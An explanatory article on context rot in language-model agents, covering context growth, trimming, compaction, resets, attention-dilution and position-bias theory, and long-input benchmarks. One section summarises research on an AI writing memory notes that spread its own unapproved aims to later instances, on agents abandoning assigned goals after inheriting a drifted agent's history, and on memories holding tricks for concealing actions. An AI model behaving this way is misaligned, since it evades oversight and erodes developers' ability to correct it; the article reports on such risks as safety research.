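# When long context hurts language-model agents, and when a fresh start helps

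## Context, agent histories and the ways of clearing them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Developers turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop in which it calls a tool, such as a web search or a command that runs software tests, reads the result and chooses the next call, until it finishes the task. In the simplest setup, everything that has happened so far stays in the model's input, which grows with every step and, over hours of work, fills with old results, abandoned attempts and the model's mistakes. Models tend to become less reliable as their input gets longer, a decline known as context rot. Developers can shorten the input, or clear it and let the agent start fresh. Some safety researchers have proposed regular clearing for other reasons. Whether clearing makes an agent less or more capable, and by how much, is disputed.

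### How an agent's context grows

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short strings of characters, often common words or pieces of rarer ones. A token averages roughly three quarters of an English word. The context is everything the model receives at one step: the developer's instructions, the conversation with the user, the results of tool calls and the model's own earlier output. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can accept at once.

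*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Separate software, called the harness, runs the loop. It sends the context to the model, carries out the tool calls in the model's output, appends the results and sends everything back. The harness therefore controls what is added to the context and what is removed from it.

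*Context engineering* (He, 2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's developer platform, shows how quickly the total climbs in a small run. The agent had to compare eight species used in ageing research, with one review document of about 41,000 tokens for each. Its instructions were to read the reviews in two batches of four and write a note after each batch. At the first step, the instructions, task and tool descriptions took up 1,058 tokens. The model requested four reviews, the harness appended them, and the second step began at 166,043 tokens. The first note brought the total to 168,242, the next four reviews to 332,821, and the second note to 335,279. When the model then wrote its comparison, text from the files made up 96% of the context and the agent's reasoning less than 2%. A coding agent's context grows the same way, with source files and test logs in place of reviews.

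The harness resends the whole context at every step, so the model in this run received about a million tokens over five steps to work through 329,000 tokens of documents. However, providers store part of the earlier computation and charge less for repeated text. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, has a window of one million tokens. With the 200,000-token window of earlier Claude models, the run would have stopped at the fourth step.

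None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to any input. They stay fixed during a session. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives two reasons why developers do not train an agent on its day's work: such updates usually make a model forget older abilities, and one day yields very little training data. Whatever an agent learns in a session therefore exists only in its context or in files it has written or changed. For this reason, Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* treats very long contexts as a possible route to learning on the job. An agent's behaviour can still change while its weights are fixed. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's effective state keeps changing as it compresses its history and draws on a growing store of memories.

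### From full history to bare reset

The obvious policy is to keep the entire history in context, and this works for short tasks. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, doubted that it could work for long-running agents, because reprocessing the entire history at each step is wasteful, years of activity would overflow any likely context window, and performance might keep degrading as the context grows very long. The alternatives differ in how much of the history they keep.

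| Method | What the model still reads | What it loses | Context at the fifth step of He's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Everything | Nothing | 335,279 tokens |
| Trimming | The task, its own earlier output, recent tool results | Old tool results | about 171,000 |
| Compaction | A summary of the session | Exact wording, minor facts, the sequence of events | 5,635 |
| Reset with handoff | The task, plus notes or files from the previous instance | Whatever the previous instance did not write down | about 5,700 |
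| Bare reset | The task, plus the latest step at most | All findings and all record of failed attempts | 1,058 |

He measured the figures for full history and compaction. The others are calculated from the same run. Trimming removes the first four reviews, the handoff adds the two notes to the opening context, and the bare reset leaves only the opening context.

Trimming removes part of the history and leaves the rest unchanged. Anthropic's *Context editing* documents a version in which the platform waits until the context passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens, and then replaces the oldest tool results with a short placeholder, keeping the three most recent. The record of each call remains, so the model can see that it once opened a file and can open it again. File contents and search results are therefore easy to recover, but a log from a test run is harder to recover if the agent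 has since rewritten the code. The model's own earlier statements mostly stay in place, including the wrong ones.

Compaction replaces the earlier history with a summary so the same session can continue. The harness has the model write the summary. Under a standard prompt in Anthropic's software, it covers the task, the current state, discoveries (including approaches that failed), next steps and any user preferences worth preserving. In Anthropic's example, compaction shrinks a history of nearly 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand. Anthropic advises against the method for tasks that need precise recall of early details. In a second run of the species comparison, He let compaction start at 180,000 tokens and then searched the resulting 2,783-token summary for six facts. The summary contained three central facts, including the 18-day lifespan of a laboratory worm, but lacked three figures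 from appendix tables. Because He had picked the six facts with that outcome in mind and searched only the summary, not the finished comparison, the result illustrates what a summary drops but doesn't show that the agent's work suffered.

In a reset with handoff, the harness clears the history and starts a new instance of the model, which reads notes or files that the old one left. A post by Anthropic on harness design contrasts this with compaction: a reset gives the agent a fresh start, but only works if the handoff holds enough for the next instance to carry on. It also complicates the harness and adds tokens and delay to each run. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, however, treats the two methods as functionally the same, since in both a model compresses what it knows for a later instance. In He's example, the two leave contexts of almost equal size. The practical difference is that an agent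 can write handoff files of any length throughout its work, and the new instance can open them when it needs them, whereas a compaction summary goes straight into the context and has to be short.

Good handoff notes are hard to write. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, the model has to work out what it knows that a fresh instance would not, which means distinguishing what it learned in the session from what was already in its weights. It must also guess how the new instance will respond to the note. Irrelevant notes also do harm, because some models give them too much weight.

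A bare reset restarts the agent from the task statement, without notes and with at most its latest step. Papers on search agents call this Discard-All. The reset clears only the context. A coding agent's edits remain on disk unless the harness restores the original files, so the restarted agent can inspect them and infer much of what happened. An agent that only searches the web leaves no such record, so it loses a far larger share of its work.

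### Why the cost of resets is disputed

The safety argument is that an agent may accumulate aims its developers never gave it. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) describes how an AI system that behaves well in nearly all its work might occasionally write a note into its long-term memory that inclines later instances toward some aim of its own. Instances with long-term aims have a motive to leave such notes, so the aim could spread through the deployment well after testers had examined the model and found nothing wrong. The post's proposed remedies include periodically deleting long-term memory and limiting context. Its author calls the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. The post is mainly about memory that outlasts a single task, but a session's history can also carry an altered goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports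 that recent models in a stock-trading simulation kept to their assigned goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when their context contained the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted. A handoff file could pass on an altered goal in the same way, so a reset with handoff protects less well than a bare reset.

One objection to clearing an agent's memory is that it also destroys what makes the agent useful. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, compares an agent that cannot learn on the job to a person with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but is hardly employable for knowledge work. Even data entry goes better once a worker has seen the common errors. An agent without memory has to work out every insight again, and may not reach it the second time. Herd also sees no easy way to delete only the harmful part, since one store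 can hold both the right folder for a report and a trick for concealing actions. Redwood Research partly agrees. Its post predicts that developers will give models long-term memory because memory is useful, and deletion is not among the measures it singles out as likely to reduce capability only slightly. Neither text measures how much usefulness is lost. Herd's case rests on an analogy with people, and how well it applies to an agent depends on how much of the agent's history is useful knowledge.

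### The net effect of a reset

The quantity at issue is the change in task success when a harness removes the history and everything else stays the same. Let S(full) be the share of attempts that succeed with full history, and S(reset) the share that succeed when the harness clears the history at some set point. The net effect of the reset is

Δ = S(reset) − S(full),

with the same tasks, the same model and the same compute budget on both sides. If an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks with its full history and 46 with resets, the net effect is +6 percentage points. A negative value is the cost that Herd's argument predicts. The figure combines a gain from removing misleading or distracting material with a loss from removing useful material, so a value near zero can mean that the history hardly mattered or that two large effects cancelled out.

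The budget needs the most care when comparing a fresh start with full history. A fresh start is also a second attempt at the problem, and a second attempt with extra compute raises success by itself. The unit used to measure the budget matters too. In He's example, a step took in 335,279 tokens with full history and 5,635 after compaction, about sixty times fewer. An equal token budget therefore allows many more steps after clearing, while an equal step budget disadvantages an agent that must spend some steps reopening files. If a task outgrows the context window, a run with full history is impossible, so an experiment can only compare methods of clearing.

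*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same quantity with the sign reversed. It gives a system a sequence of related problems, such as 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure table names. The system runs once with its accumulated experience and once with no memory of the earlier problems. Its gain on each problem is the reward with experience minus the reward without it, which removes the effect of how hard the problem is for that system. To compare tasks, the benchmark divides the average gain by the room left for improvement, so a rise from 80 to 90 on a scale of 100 counts as half of the possible improvement. A positive gain corresponds to a negative net effect of clearing between problems, not in the middle of one. The benchmark includes only tasks in which earlier problems hold information that helps with later ones, so it measures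 the loss from clearing where a history should be most useful.

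## Theories of why long inputs are harder to use

A long history can hurt an agent because the model can't simply ignore the parts it doesn't need. Theorists have offered two main reasons for this. Every added token competes for a fixed total of attention, and tokens in some positions influence the output more than tokens in others. Both reasons are based on how the models are designed, and researchers disagree about how far training can compensate.

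### How extra tokens dilute attention

Most language models are transformers, networks that process the input in a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention is the only operation that carries information from one token to another. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. It compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, and each comparison yields a score, which is higher for a better match. The softmax function then converts the scores s into weights,

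w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j),

which are all positive and sum to one. The token takes in the average of the values, weighted by w. Each layer runs several copies of this procedure side by side, called heads, and each head has its own way of scoring.

Because the weights sum to one, every added token takes some weight from the rest. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 points higher than all the others, which score the same. Its weight is e⁵/(e⁵ + n), where n is the number of other tokens and e⁵ is about 148. With 1,000 other tokens, it gets 13% of the weight. With 100,000, it gets 0.15%, and the resulting average is almost entirely irrelevant material. To get back to 13%, the relevant token would need an advantage of 9.6 points. To get half the weight, it would need an advantage equal to the natural logarithm of n, which is 6.9 for 1,000 other tokens and 11.5 for 100,000. The advantage needed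 to keep a given share of the weight therefore grows slowly, by 4.6 points for each hundredfold increase in n.

Near matches reduce the relevant token's weight far more than ordinary tokens do. If 100 of the 1,000 other tokens score only one point below the relevant one, that weight falls from 13% to 2.3%, because each near match takes as much weight as 55 ordinary tokens. An agent's history tends to contain many near matches, such as earlier versions of a file or logs from similar test runs.

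As the context grows, the instructions at its start lose attention weight in the same way. If all tokens had equal attention scores, the 1,058 opening tokens in He's species comparison would receive 0.3% of the weight by the fifth step. *LaPA²* (2025) derives that the weight on any opening text of fixed size falls roughly in proportion to one over the context length, and attention measured during text generation closely followed this curve.

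One remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length, so that the advantage grows as the input does. In a translation test reported in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), the factor made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it helped a model trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens translate longer ones. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, built the idea into language models and found that they retrieved key information from long inputs more reliably. The right size of the factor is less clear, with proposals ranging from the square root of the logarithm to its square. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, prove that the right size depends on how many competitors score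 close to the maximum.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it to read a collection of documents and output the code of the one that answers a query. On web-search queries, as the collection grew from 500 documents to 10,000 (about a million tokens), the right document's share of the attention output at a key layer fell from 0.91 to 0.01, and accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

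Part of that fall has nothing to do with attention. A conventional search model, which encodes each document separately, dropped from 95.5% to 20.2% on the same collections, because the larger ones held more documents resembling the right one. This also makes the fall in accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, from 95.0% to 16.2%, hard to interpret. Another set of questions isolates dilution better, because the conventional model fell only from 99.0% to 79.5% on it, while the language model fell from 97.0% to 0.5%. The needed document was still in the context, and accuracy recovered to 78.5% when Gollapudi and colleagues removed competing documents by letting the later layers attend only to the 256 that the earlier layers had scored highest. However, the model had trained on collections of 256 documents, about a fortieth of the largest test, so a model trained on longer inputs might lose much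 less.

Anthropic's guide to context engineering makes a looser version of the argument, describing an "attention budget" that each new token depletes, both because n tokens form n² pairs for the model to relate and because training data contain fewer long sequences than short ones. The number of pairs explains why long inputs need more computation, but doesn't by itself explain why accuracy should fall. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) treats computation and dilution as separate problems, since computation grows with the square of the length while dilution comes from sharing a total weight of one among more positions. The point about training has more support, because in both the translation test and the document-retrieval model, the trouble appeared beyond the lengths seen in training. Anthropic expects performance to decline gradually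 as length increases.

### Why the design favours the beginning and the end

Models often use a fact less reliably when it sits in the middle of the input than at either end, an effect known as lost in the middle. Dilution alone can't explain this because it affects all positions equally. Structural theories derive the U-shaped pattern from the way transformers pass information along.

Under the causal mask, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Over several layers this favours the start of the input, because the last token attends to intermediate tokens that already contain information from the first. Residual connections favour the end, because they add each token's previous state to the output of attention, which lets the last token keep much of its own content. The table shows both effects for a three-token input, assuming that each token attends equally to itself and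 all earlier tokens.

| Influence on the last token's state | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, no residual connections | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, no residual connections | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, each keeping half of the old state | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Position encodings, which mark each token's place in the input, often add to the model's preference for recent tokens by lowering the attention scores of distant ones.

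Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that without residual connections the first token's influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. This doesn't happen in large trained models. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (February 2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explained the discrepancy by including the residual connections. They proved that each further layer shifts influence toward the start, while stronger residual connections and recency-favouring position encodings shift it toward the end. As the number of layers grows without limit, the first token takes over only if the strength of attention relative to the residual connections, summed over all layers, also grows without limit.

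The results for finite depth assume that a later token never places more of its attention on the opening stretch of the input than an earlier token does. This was almost always true in the models Herasimchyk and colleagues examined. The theory leaves out the parts of the network that process each token separately, but the average discrepancy between its predictions and the influence measured in trained models was 0.09 across 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.62 for the earlier theory. The predicted profile is often U-shaped, but the proofs don't require it to be. The calculation uses residual strengths estimated from trained models, so we can't tell from the match whether the design or the training produced the bias.

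Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, addressed that gap in March by analysing networks "at birth", meaning with random weights, before any training. At that stage queries and keys are unrelated, so each token attends about equally to all earlier ones, as in the table. For a network with H layers and no residual connections, the influence of a token at relative position x, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, is

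ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!.

With two or more layers, a token's influence rises without limit toward the start of the input. Residual connections add an isolated spike in influence at the last token. An untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network showed the predicted shape on inputs of 2,048 tokens, and removing its position encoding made almost no difference. After ordinary training, the gap between the highest and lowest influence widened from about a hundredfold to a thousandfold.

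Chowdhury's proof does not fully support the conclusion that the "lost in the middle" effect is structurally inevitable. The proof concerns how much a small change to an input token would alter the final state, and a model may still correctly retrieve a fact from a position where this influence is small. Chowdhury also says that the bias may be possible to overcome and leaves open how targeted training would affect it.

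Two other papers complicate the structural explanation. *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi, 2026) also proves a U-shape for a toy model whose depth stays below a bound, but there the preference for recent tokens comes from the position encoding. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) found that the preference for recent tokens grew from layer to layer in four trained models, while the preference for early tokens was weak and faded. Some of the growth in the preference for recent tokens is unavoidable, because after the final layer the prediction depends only on the last token's state. The pattern survived when the researchers scrambled the words, so it doesn't depend on the text's meaning, but it could still be a product of training.

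### Whether models learn the bias from their data

*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) proposed a rival hypothesis, that models favour the start and end of the input because their training rewards it. The paper reported that training a 7-billion-parameter model on long texts with key information scattered throughout largely overcame the problem.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, reproduced the bias by training models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to begin with its first items, while those that had to recall only the last few items, up to seven, did best near the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together had a U-shaped recall curve. The larger Llama model stayed almost perfect at every position, though it also started recall from both ends. The network's design mattered too, since one that reads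 the list in both directions showed no preference for the start, even when trained on whole-list recall.

Wu and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained small networks. The networks developed a U-shape only when the training data favoured both the first and the last position. When the data was evenly spread, the causal mask produced a preference for the start but no rise at the end.

Separating the two accounts requires keeping a model's design fixed while changing where the relevant information appears in its training data. Yu, Han and Park (2026) did this in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* with eight pretrained models of different designs. They fine-tuned each one for document search on about 41,000 examples, with the relevant passage always at the beginning, always in the middle, always at the end, or evenly distributed. When the passage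 was always in one position, all eight models came to favour that position, even if it was the middle. Training with evenly distributed positions reduced sensitivity to position by 56–87%. These models convert documents into lists of numbers for searching and don't write answers, so the evidence about conversational models is indirect. In a closer case, *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that the language model Hunyuan-A13B had considerably less difficulty with facts placed 30–80% of the way through long inputs as it trained on more long text.

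The two accounts are compatible. In untrained networks, the design alone makes influence uneven, and retraining shows that data can weaken a preference or move it elsewhere. It is harder to maintain that such preferences are inevitable, a claim that *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested directly in November. The paper starts from the premise that a model will learn to use position as a clue whenever position carries information. If the training examples list documents in the order a search engine returned them, with the most misleading ones first, an ideal learner would discount early documents. The same learner would ignore position if the right document were placed at random and the others shuffled, because position would then carry no information.

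They added a small module to Vicuna-7B, equal to 0.25% of the model's parameters, and fine-tuned it on about 2,300 shuffled sets of 20 documents. The model had to reproduce the answer it had given after reading only the relevant document. On 735 new questions, accuracy changed as follows:

| Position of the right document among 20 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 58.0% | 49.1% | 46.7% | 48.2% | 58.0% |
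| After | 55.1% | 57.0% | 61.1% | 64.5% | 65.7% |

The dip in the middle is gone, and the small loss at the first position is within the noise. Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining slope toward the end to the model's position encoding, because the curve flattened when they compressed the encoded distances. Across six models with up to 32 billion parameters, average and worst-position accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons. Rearranging the training documents also tilted the curve in the predicted direction each time.

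So the dip in accuracy is not inevitable, at least for inputs of 10 to 30 documents. The causal mask gave early tokens the same extra attention before and after the training, but the model had learned to rely more on content, which outweighed this structural bias. These results don't show how much dilution lowers accuracy, because accuracy can be equal at every position and still fall as the input grows. Twenty short documents are also far less text than an agent collects in hours of work.

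### What the theories predict about clearing a context

If dilution is the cause, any method that removes competing tokens and keeps the needed ones should help. To get half the weight against equal competitors, a relevant token needs an advantage of 12.7 before the roughly sixtyfold compaction in He's run and 8.6 after it. The benefit should be largest when the history contains many near matches, and smaller for a model with extensive training at that length. Vicuna-7B's results give a rough idea of the possible gain. Given only the right document, it answered 76% of the candidate training questions correctly. With 19 other documents present, it averaged 52% on the test questions. The true gap may be smaller, because the questions differed and the scoring was more lenient for the single-document questions.

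If the position theories are right, a reset with handoff notes should work better than a bare reset. In a full history, the model most easily uses the task statement at the start and the latest step at the end, and has more trouble using findings from the middle. Handoff notes put those findings into a short context, near its start or end. A bare reset deletes them and keeps mainly the material the model could already use easily.

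Neither kind of theory can predict whether a reset will help on balance. Attention weights describe how accessible a fact is while it remains in the context, but not how much the agent will need it after a reset or how many steps it would take to find it again. The theories also don't account for misleading content. An outdated test result or one of the model's own earlier errors can do harm even in a short context, where attention is hardly diluted, and sharper attention to it could make things worse.

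## Tests that lengthen the input or move the needed fact

A typical laboratory test pairs one question with one passage that answers it, then varies either the passage's position or the amount of text around it. Because the researcher controls the whole input and keeps the question the same, a change in accuracy must come from the position or the added text. Since 2023, position has come to matter little for large models, at least in short inputs, but added text still lowers accuracy by an amount that depends heavily on the model and the text's content.

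### Moving the answer among 20 documents

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave the middle-position effect its name in *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and paired each with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. The model received this passage along with 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which were other Wikipedia passages of up to 100 tokens each. A search program had picked the distractors as the closest matches to the question that contained no accepted answer. The researchers varied the position of the answer passage in the list and counted a response as correct if it included an accepted answer. They also tested each model with the answer passage alone, and with no passages, so that it had to answer from memory.

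| Accuracy with 20 documents | No documents | Right one 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Right one alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 88.3% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 81.9% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 83.4% |

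The U-shape is clearest for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Moving the document containing the answer from first to tenth place lowered accuracy by 22 points, to slightly below the model's accuracy with no documents. The input was only about 3,000 tokens long. GPT-4 showed the same shape at a higher level of accuracy in a smaller test of 500 questions.

Adding 19 other passages hurt two of the other models more than the position of the right passage did. Claude-1.3's best and worst positions differ by about four points, but even its best score is 16 points below its score with the right passage alone. MPT-30B-Instruct lost at least 25 points at every position. Some of the loss occurred because the search program had selected the other passages for their resemblance to the question, and a few may have contained a reasonable answer that the scoring missed. When random Wikipedia passages replaced them, every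 model did better, but accuracy still depended on position.

Liu and colleagues also ran a test without natural language, in which the model received up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect, while the long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% in its worst case. When the researchers put the request before the list as well as after it, the GPT model got every answer right. If the request comes only after the list, the causal mask prevents the model from using it while processing the pairs. Repeating the question before the documents hardly affected results on the document test. An agent's context starts with its task statement, which should help in the same way, but the context at step 3 doesn't show which detail the agent will need at step 50.

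Another experiment compared the benefit of extra information with the harm of extra text. For each question, a search program gave the model its top results. Raising the number of results from 20 to 50 made them more likely to include the answer, but the models made little use of the added results, and accuracy rose by only about 1.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% for Claude-1.3.

By October 2026, most of the position effect had disappeared. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the document test in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, using 500 questions in each of four languages. They again used 20 documents and tested the right one in the same five positions. The table shows the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst positions.

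| Gap between best and worst position, in points | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-5.2's gap in English is about ten questions out of 500, and chance alone would produce a gap of a few questions between the best and worst of five positions. Still, most of the models did slightly better when the right document was at one of the ends, so a faint U-shape probably remains. The curve flattened further when the DeepSeek models wrote out long reasoning before answering. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which this reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2. Without it, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in about 38% of them and had not cited the most relevant document in another 28%.

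The fall from 22 points to about 2 overstates the progress, because the newer test is easier. Li and colleagues filled the list with random documents from the same dataset, while the original test used close matches. Even Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, had a gap of only 6.8 points in English, less than a third of GPT-3.5-Turbo's in 2023. Small models have improved since then, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

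### Adding text around a fixed question

*Context Rot*, a July 2025 report from Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications, doesn't trace the origin of the term in its title. The term spread quickly. In early 2026, the trade magazine R&D World, covering the release of Claude Opus 4.6, described it as the name "known in the field" for the loss of performance once an input passes a certain length. Chroma's results look more like an uneven decline than a threshold. The metaphor is also slightly misleading, because the old text doesn't decay with time. The model uses it less reliably because of the text added since.

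Many tests of long inputs make the task harder as the input grows. If a model has to trace a path through a graph, a longer input means a bigger graph, so a lower score could come from either the length or the extra work. Chroma kept the task constant by using a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence, the needle, in a long stretch of unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. The question and needle stayed the same while the amount of surrounding text changed. Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at eight input lengths and with the needle in eleven positions. The surrounding text came from essays by the investor Paul Graham or from research papers, and the researchers searched it beforehand to make sure it didn't answer the question.

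Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell more steeply when the question and needle were less alike. For each question, the researchers wrote eight needles, ranging from near-paraphrases to loosely related sentences, and scored the resemblance with five programs that compare meanings. The stronger models did well even with the loosely related needles in short inputs, so these needles were hard only in long inputs. The needle's position made no notable difference, which agrees with Li and colleagues' later result.

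In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) tested models with questions that share no significant words with the passage containing the answer. One question is which character has been to Helsinki. The only clue is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models in the main test scored less than half of what they scored on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. The newer GPT-4.1 handled longer inputs better, scoring 97.0% on short texts and 64.7% at 128,000 tokens.

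Chroma objects that nearly three quarters of the NoLiMa questions require outside knowledge, so the scores are hard to interpret as a measure of matching alone. But this doesn't explain why scores fall as the input grows, because the questions require the same knowledge at every length. Dilution is a better explanation. A word shared with the question gives the needle a large advantage in attention score, and without one the needle stands out less among thousands of other tokens. Modarressi and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind.

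Small models still do poorly on NoLiMa. In November 2026, *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* compared several remedies on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. With no remedy, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On an ordinary question-answering test, the same models started above 85% and lost only about ten points over that range. The paper's own remedy, which adjusts the position encoding to suit the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000, but the model still lost almost half its accuracy between the two lengths.

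Another remedy in that comparison, LLMLingua-2, shortens the input by deleting words it predicts are unnecessary. It made both models worse on both tests at every length. On the ordinary questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score dropped from 86.4% to 56.2% at 4,000 tokens. LLMLingua-2 doesn't take the question into account when it deletes words, so it can remove words the answer depends on. Any trimming or compaction done before it is clear what the model will need carries the same risk.

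The content of the added text also matters. Chroma took an easy needle, a remark that the best writing tip from a college classmate was to write every week, and wrote four distractors. One gave a professor's tip, another the classmate's worst advice, and another an opinion the writer no longer held. A single distractor lowered accuracy, all four lowered it further, and the harm grew with input length. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to state that they couldn't find an answer, while the GPT models most often gave a confident wrong one.

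Nobody has fully explained the results of two other variations. Needles on the same subject as the surrounding text were harder to find than unrelated needles in the essays, but only slightly harder in the research papers. Average accuracy across the 18 models was higher when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, although one might expect an out-of-place sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. If coherence itself makes a fact harder to find, agents are at a disadvantage, because a log of work on one problem is coherent text about a single subject.

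The Chroma test closest to a reset compares full prompts with focused ones. It uses 306 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory for past conversations between a user and an assistant. One question is how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. The full prompt contains about 113,000 tokens of conversation, while the focused prompt contains only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens on average. Every model did much better with the focused prompt. Reasoning before answering raised scores on both versions but didn't close the gap. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they gave no answer when uncertain. Given the full prompt for the gardening question, Claude Sonnet 4 responded that the history didn't contain the dates, although it did.

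A focused prompt resembles a perfect handoff note because it keeps everything that matters from a long history in a fraction of a percent of the text. Real notes will do worse, because the people who prepared the focused prompts knew the question and had labels marking the relevant passages. The comparison therefore shows roughly the most that clearing the context could gain on such questions.

In Chroma's last experiment, the output grew with the input, because the model had to copy a word repeated up to 10,000 times with one different word somewhere in the sequence. All the models copied less accurately as the sequence grew, and some produced words that weren't in the original. Position did matter here. Models placed the different word most accurately when it came early. Copying is an artificial task, but as in an agent's work, most of what the model reads by the end is text it has just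 written.

Chroma has a commercial interest in this subject, since its software selects passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. But it has released the code for its experiments, and its main finding agrees with those of university groups. The report presents most of its results as charts without exact figures, so it shows the direction of the effects better than their size.

### Removing distraction and retrieval failure

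The decline in these tests might occur simply because the model fails to find the needed passage or because the other text distracts it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to eliminate both causes to see whether any decline remained. They started with short problems that models usually solve: school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, small programming tasks, and sums of three variables from a list of 50. They put the evidence for each problem, such as the list of variables, at the start and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between.

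To check retrieval, Du and colleagues asked the model in a separate run to recite the evidence and the question, and counted a single wrong character as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as it did without the essays, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower. Across all the tests, they report drops of between 13.9% and 85%. Because the model recited and solved the problems in separate runs, the check can't prove that it had found the evidence while solving them, but it does show that the model could easily find it.

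To control for distraction, the researchers first replaced the essays with blank spaces, which generally reduced the drop in accuracy but didn't eliminate it. With 30,000 spaces, Llama's drop on the variable sums was still 48%, and Mistral-7B's on school mathematics was 30%. They then masked the filler completely, so that the model attended only to the evidence and the question. Accuracy still fell, even though this input differed from the short version only in the distance between the evidence and the question.

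| Task | Llama, short input | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, short input | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The likely cause of these results is the position encoding, which marks the evidence as being 30,000 tokens away. Dilution can't explain them, because masked tokens receive no attention weight. Du and colleagues connect the drop to training, which exposes models to some positions more than others. In another test, they removed the distance by putting the blank spaces first and the evidence directly before the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. In that arrangement the spaces still compete for attention, and almost nothing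 in a model's training data resembles an input that opens with 30,000 spaces.

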